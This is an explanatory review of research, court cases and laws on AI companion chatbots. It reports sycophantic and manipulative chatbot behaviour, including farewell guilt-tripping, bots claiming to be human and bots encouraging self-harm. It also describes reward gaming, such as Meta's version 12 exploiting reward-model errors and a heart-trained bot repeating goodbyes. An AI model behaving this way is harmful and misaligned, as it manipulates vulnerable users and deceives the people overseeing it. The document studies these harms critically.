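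Over the month, a warmer bot had no detectable benefit for users' emotional or social health. Conversations briefly improved people's mood, but this effect shrank over time. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

These results suggest a problem with training chatbots on ratings collected after a single conversation. Companies that do this measure the warm bot's 11-point advantage on the first day but miss how much of it disappears by the fourth week.

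### Agreeable bots and other people

A companion could also change how people feel about their friends. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic bot, a neutral bot, a challenging bot or no bot. Those with a bot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks.

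By the end, people with the sycophantic bot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. The researchers suggest that friends came to seem less satisfying because the bot made people feel almost as understood with far less effort.

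The drop in satisfaction was small, and the researchers had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure rather than a main test. They also chose topics where uncritical agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would grow or level off after three weeks.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three bots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed a more sycophantic bot less, but they were making economic decisions, whereas these people were discussing their own lives and often chose the bot they felt understood them best. Flattery could therefore bring a company users who want to talk about a breakup but drive away those who want help with a budget.

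### Giving up AI for two weeks

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked the sites. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

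Most of these people used ChatGPT for tasks, and only about 3% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without it they had asked family for recipes or colleagues for ideas. A chatbot can apparently reduce human contact by answering questions that people would otherwise have asked each other, even if it uses no flattery, guilt or romance.

Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel better. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end of the main trial, compared with 14% of the other group. The results held when the researchers adjusted for this. General well-being didn't measurably improve.

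Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the heaviest users gained the most from stopping. They probably would have if heavy use caused loneliness, which is a reason for caution about the correlation in the MIT trial. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. This would fit an effect that builds up slowly, though early adopters may differ from other people in many ways.

Evidence on AI companions themselves is more limited. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with people, but the study was observational. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomized trial by Jiang and colleagues (2026) in which, for some groups, investing in an AI relationship took time and energy away from human relationships.

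### How comfort can turn into dependence

An AI companion can make someone less lonely every evening and still leave them worse off over time. Suppose a nightly chat makes a woman 6 points less lonely, about the effect in the week-long experiment. Suppose also that she calls her friends a little less because the bot is easier to talk to, and that this raises her loneliness before each chat by 0.2 points a week. After 30 weeks, she is 6 points lonelier before each chat than she was at the start, and the chat only brings her back to that starting level. She also needs the chat more, because evenings without it are worse than they used to be.

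A study that measured her loneliness before and after each chat would find the same 6-point benefit in week 30 as in week 1. A study that compared her with similar people without a companion would find the harm only if it ran long enough. After four weeks, her loneliness before each chat would have risen by 0.8 points, or less than 0.03 standard deviations. The trial by Kirk and colleagues would probably have missed this rise, because its margin of error was about twice as large. After six months, the rise would be about 0.18 standard deviations, which a trial with as many participants should easily detect.

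The 0.2-point figure is invented, and the true figure could be zero, or negative if a companion gives people the confidence to go out more. Measuring it would require a randomized trial of at least six months, and preferably a year, that measured loneliness at random times of day instead of right after a chat. The trial should let participants choose how much to use the bot, and should track how often they see friends. Taking the companion away at the end would reveal dependence, but could also hurt people who had come to rely on it, as Replika's users found in 2023.

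None of the trials described in detail here tested the tactics used in companies' own apps, such as pleading with users who say goodbye, sending notifications that express worry, and setting message limits that can cut users off during a quarrel. A company could test these tactics by switching them off for a random group of users for a year and asking both groups how they were doing. It would also learn how much money the tactics earn. Average results could still hide severe harm to a few people, like the harm families allege in court.

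## Court cases, regulators' findings and new laws

Lawsuits over chatbots usually concern severe harm to one person, and a court can order a company to hand over records that outside researchers could not get. But legal documents vary greatly as evidence. A complaint contains one side's allegations. An internal company document can show what managers knew or wanted, although lawyers choose which passages to quote. A settlement usually ends a case without deciding who was right. A regulator makes findings after an investigation, but only on the issues covered by the law it enforces. A judgment after a trial would be the strongest evidence, but none of the chatbot cases described here has produced one.

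### Why Italy fined Replika's maker

The strongest official finding against a companion app comes from Italy, where the data protection authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, lists three grounds: inadequate age verification, no sufficient legal basis for processing emotional data, and too little openness about how Luka used the data. Luka had said that Replika was not for minors, but the authority found that the company had no way of keeping them out. The authority didn't rule on whether Replika's bots or subscription offers manipulated anyone.

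In January 2025 three American advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a 67-page complaint with the FTC accusing Luka, Replika's maker, of faked testimonials, manipulative upselling and design that exploited vulnerable users. Anyone can file a complaint with the FTC, and the agency doesn't have to act on it, so these accusations are no stronger as evidence than the opening claims in a lawsuit. Rauh and colleagues' audit of Replika's subscription screen offers some independent support for the upselling accusation.

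In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It also asked how the companies make money from engagement. Luka did not receive an order. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so it was not accusing any company of breaking the law. Such studies usually lead to a report, and this one could compare the companies' internal figures.

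### The Character.AI deaths

The most serious allegations concern teenagers who used Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) summarizes her case. Setzer had sexual conversations with bots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, and one of them encouraged him to be exclusive to it. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character.

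Juliana Peralta died in November 2023 at age 13, and her parents sued in September 2025. According to a *60 Minutes* report cited in Kentucky's complaint, she told the app's bots 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and the app never alerted her parents or sought other help.

The two sets of allegations involve different faults. A bot that asks for exclusivity does what a company would want if it cared only about keeping customers. Failing to help a child in danger is a safety failure that can happen even when nobody is trying to prolong the conversation. Both can be grounds for a lawsuit, but only the first directly concerns commercial manipulation.

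In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead, without deciding whether her claims were true. She declined to rule at that stage that the bots' output was protected speech, which would have made suing over it much harder. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired its founders, settled with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence. They also settled other families' suits. Mills counts five wrongful-death settlements, but Kentucky's complaint lists five family suits and describes a death in only two of them.

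Character.AI says it has "always prioritized safety for all users". In October 2025 it announced it would end open-ended chats for people under 18. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company calling its measures "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than its peers'. The Kentucky Attorney General replies that children could still get in by entering a false birth date. Google says it played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

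### Kentucky's evidence of motive

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first chatbot harm suit brought by a state. Daniel De Freitas is not the De Freitas who led the farewell audit.

The complaint alleges that the company designed its characters "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". According to the complaint, the company created new characters to follow demand and market trends, and tracked use by age group, including use by children who gave their age as under 13. It also allegedly used chats and session data to personalize and make money from the product. The complaint further alleges that bots claimed to be real people, contradicting the app's disclaimers.

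Most of these practices are common in consumer apps. They show that the company paid attention to engagement, but not that it knowingly chose a harmful design to keep children talking. The complaint's evidence of the founders' motives comes largely from interviews. In one, Shazeer recalled wanting to "launch as fast as we can". Kentucky uses this to argue that he ignored known dangers. It may be right, but wanting to launch quickly is different from wanting to manipulate users.

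In October 2026 Kentucky filed an unredacted version of its allegations against Character.AI. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, reports that the filing quotes bots insulting a user about their weight and encouraging people to starve or injure themselves. The filing also quotes a March 2025 email in which a user warned the company's help center that a bot had urged them to kill themselves.

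The circumstances of the chats are unclear. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) reports trying to get similar replies from the app without success. This is weak evidence because one reporter can try only a few conversations and the company had added safeguards since 2025.

The cruelest replies seem more likely to result from a model playing a hostile character and a filter failing than from a tactic to increase engagement, because an insulted customer may well leave. Kentucky could still show that the product was defective, since a defect doesn't require a profit motive.

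Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Kentucky argues in its complaint that the law doesn't protect Character.AI, because the company's own model writes the bots' replies. If courts agree, the decision could affect the whole companion industry, because a company couldn't put all the blame for a possessive boyfriend character on the user who invented him.

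### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice asking for protections for children and consumers in any sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out that the notice was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection.

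States investigating Character.AI had identified "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). This carries more weight than a private complaint, but it is not a finding that the company broke the law. The states also warned that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. A buyer would have a commercial reason to do so, because the limits shut out people who had used the app heavily.

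Users' conversations were among the assets for sale. The attorneys general say these include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, cites an example from the states' notice in which a bot posing as a therapist promised consumer groups testing the app, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." He argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a right to the data it used to build its models, though he accepts that the assets may lose value in the meantime.

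Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that Character.AI's draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had asked for. By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of the chats. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that they argued the sale would break the company's own promise.

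Character.AI's December 2 announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), reports a winning bid of over $32 million for the app, brand, models and other assets. The investment firm Octave Advisors backs the bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. Disney won a license to some of the technology, along with some of the company's legal claims, for $20 million. A year earlier, it had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters, alleging that some of the bots were sexually exploitative. Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, said the new owner was committed to upholding the platform's safety standards. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the states were still objecting ahead of a court hearing in December.

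The winning bid comes to about $1.50 per American account, compared with $9.99 for a month's subscription. Many accounts must be inactive, and the lawsuits presumably lowered the price. Still, the bidders don't seem to have expected much future profit from a typical user. In Klein and Leffler's model of reputation, a company that expects little future profit has little to lose by cheating its customers.

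### Eight states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, which share the same lawyers. The eight suits are therefore not eight separate investigations.

The main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The complaints also cover dangerous medical advice, data collection and computer crimes by AI agents. Design for engagement is a smaller part of the case. The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent.

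Sycophancy alone is weak evidence of that motive. A model can learn to flatter because people rate flattering replies highly, even if nobody at the company wanted longer conversations. OpenAI withdrew its overly agreeable 2025 update, so it was willing to undo at least one such change. Internal documents could show whether it kept its promise not to optimize for time spent. The states' case would be much stronger if OpenAI had compared two versions of ChatGPT, learned that the more flattering one made vulnerable users worse off, and kept that version because more people came back.

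In an earlier case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI's defense concerned safety rather than engagement. It said that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that count is right, ChatGPT's other replies could still have harmed him.

Earlier, in December 2025, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies asking for stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over concerns similar to those of the eight states. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced California's suit in November, but that suit is about cybersecurity incidents rather than engagement.

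### Why lawsuits can't show how common the harm is

Court files contain evidence that research trials and audits don't, such as warnings a company received and months of one person's chatbot conversations. They are also where evidence of intent is most likely to become public, though settlements often keep it private.

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often chatbots harm people. A family sues only if something terrible has happened, they have found the chats and they have a lawyer, so many harmed users will never appear in court. Some users of any popular app will also die by suicide whatever the app does. The American suicide rate for ages 10 to 19 is roughly 6 per 100,000 a year. If each of the 2.1 million minors' accounts belonged to a different child and chatbots had no effect, about 125 of those children would still die by suicide each year. A few lawsuits can't show whether the true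 number is higher or lower.

This doesn't refute the claims in an individual case. A transcript can show that a bot encouraged a particular child to hurt himself, and that is a serious fault even if the app helps most of its users.

### Which laws cover manipulation

New laws on companion chatbots often require age checks, crisis response and disclosure, but few restrict how a bot can keep someone talking.

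| Law | Timing | Disclosure and crisis rules | Rules on manipulative design |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Regular reminders that the bot isn't human; a plan for users at risk of suicide | No specific ban |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Notice if users could mistake the bot for a person; a suicide plan; break reminders for minors | No general ban |
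| Washington's HB 2225 | Passed in 2026, in force from January 2027 | Regular reminders that the bot is AI; a suicide plan | Bans manipulative ways of prolonging an emotional relationship with minors |
| EU AI Act | Manipulation ban since February 2025; disclosure rules since August 2026 | Notice that the user is dealing with AI | Bans manipulative techniques that distort decisions and are likely to cause significant harm |
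| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft published in December 2025 | Reminders, including after two hours of continuous use; a human takes over in a crisis | Bars addiction as a design goal and requires an easy exit |

As introduced, California's SB 243 would have required companies to take steps to keep chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The final law lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. According to Mills, a later California bill, SB 300, addressed manipulative engagement and emotional dependence when it cleared an Assembly committee in August 2026.

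The disclosure rules probably do little to reduce manipulation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, telling people they were talking to an AI didn't make its arguments less persuasive. The rules do address bots' lies about being human, which are still easy to find. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked bots on several platforms in November 2026 whether they were human. Bots on Character.AI and Kindroid said they were, and one on Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", while the assistant Pi said it was an AI. Phillips quotes only one or two bots per platform, and some were playing characters, so we can't tell from these replies how common such lies are. A label elsewhere on the screen might satisfy the law even while the character denies being a machine.

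Rules on design differ in how they treat the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues collected. If a bot answers a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember?", SB 243 doesn't forbid the reply as long as the user knows the bot is an AI. Washington's law covers a nearly identical tactic, simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave, but it protects only minors. China's draft would require the service to stop promptly when a user of any age asks to leave.

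The EU's ban also protects adults and covers far more than companion apps, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. But it applies only to practices that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A message that keeps someone online for another minute would rarely meet that standard by itself, though the Act's preamble recognizes that harm can accumulate over time. The ban refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques, which suggests intent, but it also covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behavior, whatever their objective. A company whose model learned to discourage users from leaving without being instructed to could argue about which part applies.

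Even Washington's list may not cover the "one more thing" farewell, the most effective in the experiments. It appeals to curiosity without showing guilt or distress, so a court would have to decide whether the law's broader ban covers it.

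## What companies found when they trained chatbots for engagement

Plaintiffs and regulators usually have to go to court to learn how a company trained its chatbot. Chai and Meta have voluntarily described some of their methods in research papers on making chatbots more engaging, and OpenAI has explained how one ChatGPT update went wrong. All three tested different models on groups of real users, so they have good evidence of how training affects usage, but they published much less about how it affects the users themselves.

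### Chai rewards replies that get an answer

Microsoft's XiaoIce team had pursued long conversations mostly by adding skills one at a time. Chai automated the search. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe a method that needs no paid raters, because it treats what users do next as their verdict on a reply. If the bot sends *N* replies in a conversation, reply number *i* gets one of two labels:

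good, if i ≤ N − K

bad, if i > N − K

*K* is the number of further messages the user must send for a reply to count as good. (The formula as printed puts one reply in both groups, but the explanation beside it makes the intention clear.)

For example, suppose a woman chats with a bot after work and leaves after its fifth reply.

| Bot's reply | Messages she sent afterward | Label if K = 1 | Label if K = 2 |
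|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Greets her | 4 | Good | Good |
| 2. Asks about her day | 3 | Good | Good |
| 3. Sympathizes about her boss | 2 | Good | Good |
| 4. Offers to tell her a secret | 1 | Good | Bad |
| 5. Tells her the secret | 0 | Bad | Bad |

The rule doesn't account for why she left, whether the secret was dull or her dinner was ready. Chance interruptions like dinner should largely cancel out over millions of conversations, but a friendly goodbye is nearly always the last reply, so it nearly always counts as bad. With *K* = 1, offering a secret counts as good and telling it counts as bad. Setting *K* to 2 partly corrects this, because a teaser that wins only one more message now counts as bad too. Chai found that 2 worked better than 1, and that higher values didn't improve on 2.

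A much smaller language model served as the reward model and scored each reply by its predicted probability of being good. The chatbot normally drafted four replies to each message and showed the user only the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-*N*.

Each tenfold increase in the number of labeled replies used to train the filter added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. With 24 million labeled replies, conversations were about 50% longer than without the filter. A company with more users can therefore learn faster what keeps them talking.

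Irvine and colleagues report conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher. The two figures come from different tests, although they present the second as a result of the first. In the 30-day retention test, they compared three reward models with no reward model. One predicted whether the user would continue, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one, and the third predicted both.

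| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model with the best retention made conversations only 17% longer. The model that made conversations longest brought the fewest people back, so some of the extra talk did little for the company after a month. All of these figures are relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% gain would raise that to about 13.

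Longer conversations don't prove the bot manipulated anyone. Chai's chatbot ran on GPT-J, a weak model by later standards, and choosing the best of four drafts probably removed many dull or confused replies. Users also asked for a different reply about 8% less often, which suggests they liked the replies they got. But Irvine and colleagues didn't study which kinds of reply the filter selected, so it could have picked teasers and pleas as well as better writing.

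The paper contains no measure of users' welfare. Irvine and colleagues treated longer conversations and return visits as signs of enjoyment, reasoning that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk longer and come back. Their averages leave out conversations of more than 100 messages, because a few enormous ones would have made the averages unstable. On one day in October 2022, 1.2% of conversations ran past 500 messages. The number of conversations that day also spiked at exactly 70 messages, the daily limit for people who hadn't paid. A filter that lengthens conversations brings more people to that limit, although the paper doesn't report how the filter affected subscriptions.

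### Some users reply because they are annoyed

Under Chai's label, an angry answer counts as a success. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues at Meta and New York University tested how much this matters. They trained several filters on 3.1 million messages that people had received from Meta's BlenderBot, using a different sign of success for each filter. Each filter chose replies from sets of 20 drafts, and a language model checked the chosen replies for bad behavior.

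| How the filter chose replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 17% | 9% |
| The user replies at all | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user replies with joy, in at least five words | 8.5% | 6% |

The percentages seem to be based on about 200 replies per filter, so the rise from 17% to 24.5% could be chance, but the gap between the two filters is too large to be chance. Pang and colleagues suggest that the first filter may have learned to favor replies that provoke users into writing once more. Human judges liked those replies no better than the originals, but they preferred the replies chosen for joy.

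Nobody chatted with these filtered bots, so the study can't show whether provocation would have kept people talking. It does show that a company can train a ruder or a kinder bot on the same conversations, depending on the label. But a joy label could steer a bot away from a serious subject that a user needs to discuss.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built 15 versions of the language model behind these characters, starting in January 2024. Seven came before the public launch that July. Meta tested each of the other eight for seven days, usually sending 10% of its traffic to the new version and another 10% to the current one.

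The team judged each version by two measures of engagement:

breadth = average, over everyone in the group, of (days active ÷ days in the test)

depth = total use ÷ number of people who used the characters at all

Total use can be measured by the number of messages sent. Suppose four people are active on 7, 2, 1 and 0 days of the week and send 60, 20, 10 and 0 messages. Together they are active on 10 of a possible 28 days, so breadth is about 36%. The three active people send 90 messages, so depth is 30 messages per active person. An 8.8% gain in breadth would raise it to about 39%, and a 19.4% gain in depth would raise it to about 36 messages.

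Depth can rise because a light user leaves, even if nobody writes more. If the person who sent 10 messages dislikes the new version and never opens it, depth rises from 30 to 40. Breadth would fall in that case, so the two measures need to be read together.

The table shows the change each release produced. The last two columns show how often Meta's reward model rated the new version's replies above the old version's, on conversations from users and from internal testers. A rate of 50% means no improvement.

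| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (could be chance) | +3.5% (could be chance) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% (could be chance) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% (could be chance) | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
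| 15 | +0.4% (could be chance) | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight releases as improvements on both measures. The detailed results support six, because version 8 slightly reduced breadth, and only four releases clearly improved both. The largest gains in breadth and depth also came from different versions. If the gains lasted and compounded, the eight releases together would have raised breadth by roughly 20% and depth by roughly 75% by spring 2025, but a one-week test can't show whether they lasted.

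### What Meta rewarded

The main training signal for Meta's characters came from annotators, not directly from how long people kept chatting. The annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then picked the more engaging of two possible replies. Meta used their choices to train the reward model that guided the reinforcement learning.

Meta also trained models to predict what users would do, such as write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It used these two predictions only to help select training examples, because Nie and colleagues considered them too easy to exploit as direct rewards. Other researchers have studied this danger with simulated users. People often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a useful clarifying question, so a model trained on thumbs-ups would learn to ask fewer questions and write more. People also tend to give a thumbs-up at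 the end of a chat, when the bot is thanking or flattering them.

Although annotators guided the model's training, Meta decided which changes to keep based on how users behaved in A/B tests. For example, the company switched to another method of reinforcement learning after it increased breadth by 1.5% in a test. Version 10 began sending pictures that users hadn't asked for, and Nie and colleagues credit these with much of that version's gain.

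Some of a chatbot's habits become more common during training even though they aren't rewarded. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, so using emojis couldn't affect a reply's score. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A clingy tone could presumably spread the same way, which is another reason a manipulative message is weak evidence of what the company rewarded.

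### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 was Meta's biggest improvement yet by the reward model's estimate, with a win rate of 70.7% on user traffic. But people who used it wrote less than people who used the previous version, and engagement depth fell 2.9%.

A reward model only estimates what annotators would prefer, and Meta's was often wrong. When the team tested reward models on later batches of comparisons from live chats, the models identified the reply annotators preferred only 50% to 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Retraining on each new batch raised this to between 61% and 67%. A chatbot trained heavily to score well on such a model learns to give replies that the model overrates. The internal win rate of 43.7% was a sign that this had happened, because on those conversations the reward model more often gave the old version the higher score.

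Meta concluded that win rates should stay below 65%, but the evidence for that exact limit is thin. Nie and colleagues write that later versions kept to it, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the best breadth of any version. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did well. A large gap between the two win rates fits the failure better than the 65% limit does.

The episode also shows that this kind of testing gives users little protection. Meta noticed the problem because engagement fell. If the reward model's mistakes had made people chat more and feel worse, version 12 would have passed the same test.

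Nie and colleagues tracked safety violations, needless refusals, preachy replies and whether the bot stayed in character. They describe the product as centered partly on "well-being", but report no measure of users' well-being. Some of the improvements probably helped users. By version 8, the share of replies that violated a character's instructions had fallen from 26.6% to 5.8%, and needless refusals later became rarer in user traffic. People who write a character presumably want it to behave as written, but this also means that a character written as a possessive boyfriend will act possessively more often.

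### Training on hearts teaches a bot to say goodbye

Another Meta team did use a signal from users as a direct reward. Users of Meta AI, the company's assistant, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). Only about 1 in 1,000 replies got one, so the team deliberately overrepresented those replies in the million examples it collected.

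They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention. People whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. (The odds are the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning.) This is a correlation, and cheerful or enthusiastic people may both give more hearts and come back more. Later training raised hearts from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. If the first-day share means hearts per reply, and if hearts caused people to return, that increase would raise the odds by only about 0.02%.

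The reward model was better at predicting hearts. Han and colleagues used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on 10,000 prompts, then compared the scores with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. But none of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, so the result doesn't show that the score stays accurate once a chatbot is trained to raise it.

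The team then trained three versions with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score, which comes from another reward model rather than from users, fell by about 4% in one version and 16% in the other. Safety violations rose slightly in both.

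People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Through training, the chatbot therefore learned to write things like "bye, sending love!" and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example from the version with the highest weight, a user typed gibberish several times and the bot answered each message with another warm farewell.

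Chai's label rewards the chatbot when the user sends another message, so it discourages goodbyes, whereas rewarding hearts encourages them. Neither reward depends on whether the conversation should end. Training on user feedback doesn't automatically make a chatbot prolong conversations, and in this case, saying goodbye to earn hearts would probably have shortened them.

Hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may want a warmer tone. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalized the bot for rightly refusing a request. Han and colleagues measured helpfulness and safety separately, but they did not measure whether the people asking for relationship support felt or did any better.

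### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

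OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward counts for 90% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Training can therefore start to produce flattery even if nobody intends it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no test separating the effects of the different changes.

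OpenAI's checks before launch mostly looked good. The few users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but the launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users. It later called that decision "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

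*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, later reported how much usage mattered in that decision. Four employees said that users preferred the winning version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version was too eager to validate people and keep the conversation going, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics.

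The sycophantic version of OpenAI's model had more return visits. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, which says its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", among other things. It also fits a promise not to optimize for time spent, because people can return every day without staying long. But it weakens OpenAI's argument that return visits show a product is useful, since the company concluded that the sycophantic version was worse. It is unclear how many of the additional visits came from flattery, because the update was also meant to make the model more capable.

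The test group had liked the update, but users complained loudly once everyone had it. Those who complained may not have been typical. People may also enjoy flattery in a single reply but tire of it over a weekend, much as participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial enjoyed warm bots less as the weeks passed.

The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a March version that was also sycophantic, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic.

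The April update was also part of a longer effort to train GPT-4o on users' preferences. ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI had trained the model heavily on their choices, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Early versions trained this way did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people loved them. Someone who worked on the model called the increase in daily users a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that relying too much on this kind of feedback could make the model unsafe.

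### What OpenAI knew about its users' welfare

Unlike Chai and the two Meta teams, OpenAI had studied users' welfare. Its trial with MIT measured outcomes such as loneliness, but it compared ways of chatting rather than models trained on different feedback. OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its pre-launch checks. The people deciding on the April update could therefore see whether users came back, but not whether they were lonelier or more dependent.

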